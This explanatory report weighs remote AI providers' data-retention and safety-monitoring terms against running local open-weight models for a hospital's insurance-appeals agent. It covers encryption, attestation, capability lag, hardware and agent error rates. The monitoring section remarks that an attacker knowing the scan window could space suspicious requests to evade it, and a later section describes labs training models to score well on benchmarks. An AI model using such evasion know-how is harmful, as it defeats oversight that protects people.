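Both systems can use encryption keys that the customer controls. Usually, one key encrypts the text, and a master key in the customer's own key service encrypts that key. OpenAI does this for text on its own servers, with the master key in a key service that the customer runs at Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. To read the stored text, the provider's software has to send the customer's service a request to decrypt the first key. The hospital can log or refuse these requests.

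An intruder who copied the provider's disks would get only scrambled text. A hospital that ends its contract can disable the master key, which makes the stored copies useless even if the provider never deletes them. But encryption protects only stored text, so disabling the key doesn't affect anything the provider's software has already unlocked and copied elsewhere.

### Anthropic's system step by step

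A hospital that wants to use Fable 5.2 for appeals first creates a storage area in its own Amazon or Google cloud account. The hospital decides who can open it, turns on access logs and sets its own encryption keys. The harness then sends its calls as before, and filters check each request as it arrives. After Claude answers, the prompt and the answer go to the hospital's storage area. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

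Automated monitoring then scans the stored text over a rolling time window for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen an access key. As of September, Anthropic had not said how long the window was. An attacker who knew its length would know how far apart to space suspicious requests. When the monitoring finds a pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The hospital's security staff collect the report from their storage area or through the API, compare it with the stored text and decide what to do.

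Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service work slightly differently. There the cloud company runs the monitoring, and all the data stay in its systems.

Customers have to turn on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. A hospital that sets up the storage but not automated review may not have excluded human reviewers.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system. At 1.35 million tokens an appeal and roughly four bytes a token, 600 appeals take up about 3 gigabytes, which costs cents a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Staff time costs more, because somebody at the hospital now has to answer the alerts. The hospital also now keeps a month of clinic notes in storage outside its medical record system, and it can't hold a provider responsible if someone breaks in.

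### OpenAI's system step by step

OpenAI's system stores less. According to Convective, which summarises OpenAI's developer guide, the system keeps a call only if a safety classifier flags it for review or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the prompt and answer and saves them in the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. If the classifier flagged 1 call in 1,000 and the sampling rule picked another 1 in 100, the system would keep about 9 of the hospital's 800 daily calls. But most calls include the clinic notes, so even one record can expose a patient's history.

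OpenAI keeps an index that references each record, and its automated checks use the index to find related calls and read them together. If the checks find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still do not see the text. A customer who appeals can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text, though a hospital would need to remove the patient's details first.

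With customer-managed keys turned on, OpenAI cannot open a record with its own key alone. The August preview also described an optional version in which OpenAI stores the encrypted text and the customer controls the keys.

### What each provider still sees

The new systems change what the providers keep and who can read it, but the text still passes through the providers' machines.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
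|---|---|---|
| Text while the model answers | Readable to the machines that run Claude | Readable to the machines that run the model |
| Stored text | Monitoring software reads it, but staff do not | Monitoring software reads it, but staff do not |
| Alerts | The customer receives them; the September announcement mentions no copy for Anthropic | Category and severity |
| Record of what is stored | None described | An index and a reference to each record |

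DeepLearning.AI's article, which appeared before either system launched, points out that a provider can truthfully say its employees cannot see the text while its own software unlocks and reads all of it. The hospital then has to trust that the software reports only what the provider says it reports, and that no engineer or intruder can change it. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how its software would read text that its staff could not, or published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since referred customers to a technical white paper. A hospital should ask both companies whether an outside auditor has tested the system now running.

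### When OpenAI can withdraw ZDR

Two clauses in OpenAI's developer documentation let the company make particular models ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for particular customers. Both require it to notify the customer in writing beforehand.

Under its "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing" clause, OpenAI keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No person reviews the logs unless the law requires it. The documentation lists no conditions for using this clause.

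The "Safety Retention" clause lets OpenAI keep text that its classifiers flag as a likely breach of its rules, and lets staff read that text. The clause applies where OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Unflagged text stays under the customer's existing terms.

Under either clause, a hospital with OpenAI's health data contract may keep sending patient records once OpenAI has set up the hospital's account for this, even though OpenAI now stores some of them. The appeals agent could therefore keep working legally after the protection that the hospital's privacy office approved had ended. The hospital should make sure the notice goes to someone who can stop the agent, because a general billing address may not reach that person.

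The Anthropic dispute and these clauses both concern a provider's decision about the terms on which it will offer a model. A provider that promises ZDR today can decide that a more capable model is too dangerous to offer on those terms, and the customer must then accept new terms or stay with an older model. An institution can prepare by keeping its harness compatible with a local model and more than one provider.

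### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets the customer's own software check some of what the customer would otherwise have to trust the provider to do. It relies on processors that encrypt the memory they use, with keys that never leave the chip. The machine's operator can start it or switch it off but cannot read what is in its memory. Recent Nvidia graphics processors also have a protected mode, in which they encrypt the data they exchange with the main processor.

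Suppose the hospital sends its appeal to such a service. When the server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, which changes if anyone alters that software. When the hospital's harness requests an attestation, the processor returns the fingerprint signed with a key that its manufacturer built into the chip. The graphics processor provides its own attestation. The harness checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. It also sends a fresh random number with its request and checks that the number appears in the reply, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

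The harness sends the clinic notes only after this check. It encrypts them with a key included in the attestation, and they can be decrypted only inside the machine's protected memory, where the model reads them and writes the draft letter. The letter is also encrypted on its way back. If the provider had changed the software to keep a copy, the fingerprint would differ and the harness would not send anything.

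This works only if someone knows what the expected software does. The attestation identifies the program that is running, but even a program that saves every prompt has a valid fingerprint. Services therefore publish their code and a way to reproduce the fingerprint from it, so outside experts can look for flaws. The model's weights can stay secret because the customer needs to check only the program that handles the text.

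Several such services are in operation. Tinfoil, an American start-up, sells access to open-weight models, and its software checks the attestation before sending a prompt. Apple has used a related design since 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones. Google offers its Gemini models on servers in a customer's own building, where confidential computing also protects the weights from the customer. This gives institutions that can afford the hardware something close to local use of a closed model.

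The protected mode slows processing only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 processor, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that it slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and barely slowed large models with long inputs, because the delay comes from moving data between processors, not from the calculation. Yin co-founded a company that sells confidential computing, but a 2025 study by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found a similar loss of 4 to 8% in throughput on the same chip. If the 40 calls of an appeal take ten minutes, 8% adds less than a minute. The slowdown may be larger for frontier models, which run across many chips and need the traffic between them encrypted.

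Researchers have broken the protections of confidential computing, most strikingly with physical access to the machine. In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, they placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. By watching the encrypted traffic, they recovered secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines, including keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. Intel and AMD do not consider this kind of attack one that their products are meant to stop. Confidential computing therefore gives strong protection against a remote intruder or an ordinary employee, but weaker protection against whoever controls the building. A provider that rents its machines from a separate cloud company reduces this risk, because the two companies would have to cooperate to carry out the attack.

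The same technique could answer the doubt about safety monitoring, because a provider could prove which monitoring program reads the stored text and what that program can send out. Tetali, head of the OpenAI team that works on such systems, argued in the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and encryption can support safety checks without routine human access. Tetali names software updates as one difficulty. Every new version has a new fingerprint, so customers have to approve each update or trust someone else to do it, and a provider in the middle of an attack may not want to wait. Appeals are also awkward to handle when nobody at the provider can read the disputed text.

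### Computing on encrypted text

In principle, a provider could run a model on the notes without being able to read them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. The hospital would encrypt the notes and keep the key, so it would not have to rely on a chip maker or attestation. However, the computation is very slow. Encrypted numbers take up far more space than the originals, and each operation adds random noise that the computer must regularly remove in a slow step. Language models also use functions other than addition and multiplication throughout, and these need long approximations. *Cachemir* (2026), one of the faster systems, takes a little under 100 seconds on a graphics processor to produce one token with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. If the agent wrote 300 tokens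 in each of its 40 calls, the appeal would take about two weeks. The hospital's own computers could run the same model on readable text in minutes.

### Questions to put to a provider

The hospital should get written answers to the questions below before it sends out any real records, because changing the terms is slow and expensive once staff depend on the agent. Some of the questions are based on Convective's list for companies that buy AI services.

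| Question | What a useful answer names | What the hospital can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does the protection cover our account, this model and every feature the agent uses? | The contract term, the models and the excluded features | Its account settings, and which features its harness calls |
| What do you keep, and for how long? | Periods for ordinary text, flagged text, files and caches | Files and stored answers that it can list, but not the provider's internal logs |
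| Who can read stored text, and who holds the keys? | Job roles, the key owner and how reviewers get access | Every use of its own keys and storage, through its logs |
| Where do the safety checks run, and what do they send you? | The location and the exact contents of an alert | The alerts it receives, but not what the software does with the text |
| When can you change these terms? | The conditions, the notice period and the recipient of the notice | The contract |
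| Which other companies receive our text? | A current list, with each company's task | The published list, but not what those companies do |
| Can you prove which software processes our text? | An attestation, the published code and an audit | The attestation, automatically before each session |

A simple test can catch a wrong setting. The harness sends OpenAI a request to store an answer, then tries to fetch the answer by its identifier. Under ZDR the service ignores the request to store, so the fetch should fail. If it succeeds, the project has the wrong setting. A failed fetch shows only that the hospital cannot retrieve the answer, and a copy might still exist somewhere else.

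If the hospital cannot check whether the provider is keeping a promise, it has to rely on an auditor's report, if the provider will share one, and on its right to claim damages. It can claim only if it learns of the breach, and the contract may cap the amount. OpenAI accepts liability for its subcontractors' work as if it had done the work itself, subject to the limits in the main agreement. Before signing, the hospital's lawyers can compare those limits with the cost of notifying and compensating 600 patients.

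## How far local models trail the best remote ones

If no provider's terms are acceptable, the hospital has to run the appeals agent on a weaker local model. The local model is weaker partly because the strongest closed models outperform every open-weight model, and partly because the strongest open-weight models are too large for most hospitals' machines. On one index that covers all of these models, the leading closed model scored 368 in early December 2026, the leading open-weight model 337, and the leading workstation-size models 300. Hardware therefore accounted for 37 of the 68 points between the workstation-size models and the leading closed model.

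### Putting models on one scale

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight or local model matching it. Measuring it across years requires scores that stay comparable over time. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) does not last long enough to provide them, because the best models soon solve nearly all of its tasks and testers move on to harder ones.

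Item response theory, a method from school testing, gets around this by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. In its usual form, a model of ability *θ* scores

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *b*, where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. It can then rank two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as enough other models took both of the benchmarks involved.

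*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the version of the theory used for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same theory for its Progress Index. Points on either scale mean nothing by themselves, but Epoch AI reports that when ECI launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead on ECI can handle tasks about three times as long (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

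### How long open-weight models take to catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before an open-weight model's release the public could first use a closed model with at least the same Progress Index score. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. On that date, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. The lag is shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

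The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. This lag matters to an institution whose rules exclude Chinese models, although a model running on the hospital's own machines doesn't have to send anything to its maker.

Epoch AI's estimate of about four months is an average for January to May 2026, when the gap averaged 8 ECI points. The lag of a single model can change a lot with a small change in its score. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score 153 days earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would only have matched GPT-5, which came out 256 days earlier. That would add more than three months to the lag, and 1.6 points is well within Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

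In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark suits only the models of its time. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras and average a few typical benchmarks within each. In the first era, open-weight models did not match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

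The halving is based on three eras and refers to the time others took to match the model that opened each one. Closed models kept improving in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leading labs released a new model every 120 days on average in the second era and every 51 days in the third. Open-weight models were therefore about two releases behind when they matched o1-preview and about three behind when they matched Opus 4.5. By the time Kimi K2.6 appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

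In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used another Artificial Analysis index and put the lag at 3.4 months in mid-2026, down from a peak of 9.8 months in December 2024.

The longest recent estimates of the lag come from private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. The lag can be measured by comparing when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each 5-percentage-point mark on 17 benchmarks. In 2026, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On this measure, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

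| Measurement | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cloutier and colleagues, two pairs of models | April and June 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | Mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | November and December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

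### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train for a public benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues describe how model makers build many practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks, so the model does well on the benchmark and less well on work that looks different. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks that the leading Chinese labs concentrate on benchmarks slightly more than the American ones, partly because they want to be seen close behind the leaders. The Chinese labs can also buy practice environments cheaply after the American labs have paid full price for them. Lambert adds that open-weight models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but rejects the idea that they are good only at benchmarks.

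Private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often reach open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to store prompts, and faults in a host's software can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped its models reach high scores early. Even so, an insurance appeal resembles a private benchmark in that few labs are likely to have trained on this hospital's files and this insurer's website.

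Closed labs also hold back trained models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so comparisons based on release dates understate how far ahead closed labs are internally. This doesn't affect the hospital's choice, since it cannot use an unreleased model.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI's figures of 8 points and four months imply that closed models gained about 2 points a month. If they had gained 4 a month, the lag would have been two months, although the open-weight model would have been just as far behind in ability. The hospital's agent makes its mistakes because of that difference in ability, so the gap in score is a better guide than the lag to how much worse the agent will be today.

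Measuring the gap in months is more useful for deciding whether to wait. If open-weight models stay four months behind, the hospital can expect to have roughly today's best remote quality in four months, provided it can run the model. The best remote models will have improved by then, but appeals do not get harder at the same rate, so once a local model handles them well enough, a better remote one adds little.

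### Equal scores and unequal work

In August 2026 Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, yet the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues explain that Anthropic has built better software around its model and that benchmarks are an imperfect measure of real work. A hospital can address the software gap because it chooses the harness for a local model, and the harness made a large difference in the hospital-administration tests described earlier.

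*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, claims more generally that closed models have so far been more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores. In the April article, Lambert had listed weaknesses that users notice, such as trouble with long contexts and the need to restart an agent's context more often. Both problems would affect an agent that carries a dozen pages of clinic notes through 40 calls. The mid-2026 article also predicts that open-weight models will win a growing share of repetitive automation. Appeals are closer to that kind of work than to the work of a research analyst with a new question every hour.

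Results on some agent tests support that expectation. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max completed 51.3% of simulated customers' banking requests in August, the best result of any model tested. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical command-line work, Kimi's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model an Artificial Analysis score of 55, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Fable 5.1. An institution that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro itself would lose little performance on tests like these.

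### How much memory a model needs

Few institutions can run it. A model's weights take up

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

bytes of memory. Kimi K3, which has the same basic design as K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they need 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The files are slightly larger, about 1.56 terabytes according to Featherless, a company that hosts models, partly because the format stores a scaling factor with each small block of numbers.

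Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. It consists of 896 sub-networks, called experts, and selects 16 at a time. This makes the model faster, but all the experts still have to stay in memory because each token may need different ones.

A graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but that leaves no room for the working memory in which the model stores intermediate results for every token in its context. Alibaba's Qwen team publishes the dimensions of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, so its working memory can be calculated. Sixteen of its 64 layers each store 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes per number, for a total of 65,536 bytes per token. The other layers keep a state that does not grow with the text. The full context of the appeal, 54,000 tokens, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and the longest context the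 model handles without adjustment, 262,144 tokens, would need about 17.

This model's weights take 13.5 gigabytes at exactly 4 bits per parameter, and about 17 in a common compressed format. Processing the appeal takes another 3.5 gigabytes of working memory, for a total of about 20 gigabytes with the compressed format. That fits on a 32-gigabyte card and, barely, on a 24-gigabyte one. Processing a second appeal at the same time would need another 3.5 gigabytes.

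### Workstation, server and cluster

The table shows hardware an institution could buy and the strongest model with a known Progress Index score that would fit on each option. The prices are rough and leave out staff and electricity.

| | Workstation | Single server | Large server or cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One 32 GB card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 | Eight data-centre processors with about 1,100 GB in all | Eight of the newest processors with 2,300 GB, or 64 and more |
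| Rough price | $5,000 | $150,000 to $400,000 | $500,000 to $4 million |
| Example | Qwen4 35B A3B, 35 billion parameters | Amazon Ergo, 1.1 trillion | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion |
| Weights at 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 550 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Progress Index | 300 | 323 | 337 |
| Points behind Fable 5.2 | 68 | 45 | 31 |

The workstation price includes the rest of the computer as well as the card, which cost under $2,500 by itself in 2025. CraftRigs' *Kimi K2.5 and Local AI Coding* prices eight of Nvidia's older H100 processors at $150,000 or more. CraftRigs earns commission on hardware sales, and newer processors cost considerably more, so the server and cluster figures are estimates that a hospital should replace with a supplier's quote.

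Companies that sell computing disagree about what hardware Kimi K3 requires. Yotta Labs (2026) rules out a server with eight 192-gigabyte processors, because the weights would fill its memory, and recommends about 2 terabytes. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, lists a server with eight Nvidia B300s as sufficient. At 288 gigabytes each, they have more than 2 terabytes in total. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. Eight B300s are enough to load the model and serve a few users, while Moonshot's recommendation makes sense for a company with thousands. A hospital with 20 appeals a day would probably manage with one large server.

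Some models between these sizes are also useful. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranks Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt among the leaders of its class. It has 74 billion parameters, so its weights take 37 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on a single data-centre processor. Petronella Tech's *Open-Weight LLM Leaderboard* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, running on two Nvidia H200s, fixed 113 of 150 real software faults (75.3%), about the same as the much larger GLM-5.2 (76.0%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which succeeded V4 Flash, ranks third in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. If it is about the same size as V4 Flash, a modest server can run a model close to the best open-weight ones.

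Hardware bought to run a leading open-weight model can also become too small for later ones, because the leading models keep growing. Llama 3.1, a leader in 2024, had 405 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, had a trillion, and Kimi K3, released six months later, had 2.8 trillion. A hospital that bought eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, for Kimi K2.5 could not have loaded Kimi K3. It could still have run new models of the size it had planned for, and these have improved quickly.

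### What a workstation can run in 2026

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single consumer graphics card could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because makers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks. The models it tested are now obsolete. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting. The best closed models scored 57.

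Qwen3.8 27B followed in August and narrowed the difference further. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and came one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. Since yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, released in March, Qwen3.8 27B was at least five months behind the frontier at release. The leading small models have improved little since, so the lag is at least nine months as of early December. By this measure, the lag is still within Epoch AI's old range.

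The results on agent tasks look even better. The Qwen team compared the model with its predecessor and with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released six months earlier.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| Operating a computer through its screen (OSWorld-Verified) | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| Long office tasks (CoWorkBench) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
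| Repairing software (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |

Opus 4.6 did best on the denied-claim tasks in the hospital-administration tests, but a model that fits on one card now beats it at operating a computer, which is much of what the appeals agent does. Two of the comparisons need care, because CoWorkBench is Alibaba's own benchmark and the two SWE-bench Pro scores come from different versions of the test. The Qwen team corrected faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks and retested the other models, but kept the officially reported score for Opus 4.6.

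The gap is much larger on harder tests. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its Intelligence Index around more demanding work, much of it done by agents, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists the same 27-billion-parameter model at 20. Every model lost points in the change, so that score can't be compared with the earlier 52. It can be compared roughly with the 53 to 58 that the leading models scored in October. The index was already harder by then, since Kimi K3 had scored 60 in August and its improved successor scored 55. The small model's score was nearly 90% of Kimi K3's in August, but on the harder tests it is well under half of the leaders'. A workstation may be adequate if appeals resemble the older tests, but not if they resemble the new ones.

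Small models fall between these impressions on the Progress Index, which is meant to keep one scale over time. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* gives Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini 300 each in early December. Scores shift by several points as new results arrive. Nanbeige4.3-33B had 306 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* on 20 November and 299 about two weeks later, so a five-point difference is not a good reason for a hospital to choose one small model over another.

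Small models are especially weak at factual knowledge because they have fewer parameters in which to store facts. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers, so a model that gets more wrong than right scores below zero. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10. The hospital can work around this weakness by making the agent look up the drug policy and quote from it. If the agent writes from memory that a guideline recommends the drug, a local model is more likely than a remote one to have invented the guideline.

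Speed is also a limit. Qwen3.8 27B takes 28.8 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index when a hosting company runs it. If an appeal took as long on the hospital's card, 20 appeals a day would occupy it for 9.6 hours. Turning off step-by-step reasoning cuts the time to 13.3 minutes, but in November it also lowered the Progress Index score from 303 to 262. That 41-point loss is larger than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

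Developers who use such models describe them as helpful within limits. Georgi Gerganov, who created a popular program for running models locally, wrote in June that he used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same model scored 77.2% on a software benchmark, compared with 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Ellis, in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, objects to people who conclude from these scores that local models are only 12% behind. On those figures, the local model failed twice as often.

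### What compression costs

Model makers usually publish weights with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation compresses the weights by rounding each one to fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block and rounds every number to the nearest step. If the steps are 0.1 apart, 0.23 becomes 0.2. Quantising Qwen3.8-27B to 4 bits cuts its weights from 54 gigabytes to about 17, so the model can run on a consumer card instead of a data-centre processor.

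Rounding to 8 bits usually changes a model's answers very little. At 4 bits the loss is still small for most models, but quality tends to fall quickly below that. The loss could matter more for agents than for single questions, because an early mistake stays in the context of every later call. Published scores are normally for the uncompressed model, so the hospital should test the compressed file it intends to run.

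Some models can't be compressed much further. Moonshot applied 4-bit rounding during the later stages of Kimi K3's training so that the model adapted to it, so a "4-bit version" of Kimi K3 is no smaller than the original. Rounding to 2 bits would halve the file size but leave only four possible values for each parameter, and the model wasn't trained for that.

The choice of model matters more than its size on disk. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* compares models compressed in the same 4-bit format. Qwen3.6-27B scored highest and takes up less than 17 gigabytes. Google's Gemma 4 26B is about the same size and scored 34.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model in the claim-denial agent that ran on Groq's servers, scored 18.7% and takes up 62.8 gigabytes, nearly four times as much as Qwen3.6-27B. It dates from August 2025, and less than a year of progress since then more than made up for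 the smaller models' size.

Wrong settings can do more damage than compression. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a language model uses when it picks each token. Petronella Tech first tested DeepSeek V4 Flash with the randomness switched off and got 67.3% on the software benchmark. It later got 75.3% with the settings DeepSeek recommends. With the newer build, switching the randomness off left only 2.7% of the proposed repairs usable. A remote provider finds and fixes such problems for all its customers, but a hospital that runs its own model has to find them itself.

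### What fine-tuning on in-house data can add

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the institution's own examples, often by adjusting a small set of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. A hospital that files 20 appeals a day collects about 5,000 a year, along with the insurers' decisions, and can use them to teach a local model which documents a particular insurer wants, how the hospital's letters should look and which codes belong to which drugs. The decisions are an imperfect guide to the quality of the letters, because a strong case can succeed with a poor letter.

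There is little public evidence on how much fine-tuning improves an agent that works through many steps. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further and raised its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%, but it used far more computing power than a hospital has and trained across hundreds of subjects. *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder*, a volunteer's fine-tuned version of a Qwen model, scored 67.0% on a software benchmark, while the original model had scored 75.25%. The fine-tuned version was tested with step-by-step reasoning off, which may explain the drop, so it is unclear whether the extra training helped or hurt.

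Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to fix a narrow, repeated mistake, such as leaving out a required form, than to close a gap in general ability. Models can repeat training text, so a model trained on real appeals needs the same protection as the records. The hospital should not share it with other clinics unless patients' details were removed from the examples before training.

The gains from fine-tuning a local model may not last long. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Qwen3.6-27B scored 13.3% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2%. A hospital that had spent the summer fine-tuning the older model could have found in August that the new one did better without any fine-tuning. The hospital could still use its cleaned-up training examples to test each new model and, if the model still makes the same mistakes, to train it.

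## Measuring how often each agent fails

General capability scores rank models, but the hospital needs to know how many more appeals a local agent would get wrong than a remote one. That number depends heavily on the length of the job, because an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail most long tasks.

### How small differences grow over many steps

Suppose an appeal takes *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. The appeal succeeds only if every step does, which has probability

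*p*ⁿ

Over 50 steps, an agent with *p* = 0.99 completes about 61% of appeals and an agent with *p* = 0.97 completes about 22%, so a difference of 2 percentage points per step leads to a difference of nearly 39 points per appeal.

Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. An agent might notice that it opened the wrong patient's file, close it and open the right one. If it notices a failed step and puts it right with probability *r*, the step succeeds with probability

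*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

With *r* = 0.7, the two agents' step success rates rise to 0.997 and 0.991, and they complete about 86% and 64% of 50-step appeals.

| Steps | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.99, *r* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.97, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 97% | 91% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 86% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 74% | 40% |

Recovery can make up for a weaker model. An agent that errs on 3% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors leaves the same number uncorrected as one that errs on 1% and repairs 70%. The hospital can raise *r* with ordinary software, for instance by having the harness reject any letter with a date that isn't in the clinic notes. But a weaker model probably notices fewer of its own mistakes. If the local agent repaired only half of them, it would complete 47% of the 50-step appeals. Errors can't be repaired after the agent submits the appeal, so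 checks have to run before submission.

### Where the formulas go wrong

Both formulas treat steps as independent, but an agent's steps are linked because each call includes the results of earlier ones. If the agent misreads the date on which the first drug failed, the wrong date goes into both the letter and the insurer's form, so comparing the two at the end won't reveal the error.

Appeals also differ in difficulty, so *p*ⁿ can underestimate how many the agent completes. Suppose the agent makes no errors on the simple half of the hospital's appeals and errs on 2% of steps in the hard half. Its average success rate per step is 0.99, so the formula predicts that it completes 61% of appeals. It actually completes all the simple appeals and 36% of the hard ones, or 68% overall.

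Running the same task repeatedly shows these differences. In 2024 the company Sierra published τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run. If every task had a 61% chance of success, the model would have completed only 2% of them in all eight of eight runs. It completed about a quarter, so it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all. A hospital that finds the same pattern could give its agent the kinds of appeal it handles successfully every time and leave the rest to staff.

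In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the first formula with data from METR, a research group that measures time horizons. He replaced steps with the minutes a skilled person would need, and found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the data fairly well. An agent with a time horizon of *h* would then complete a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

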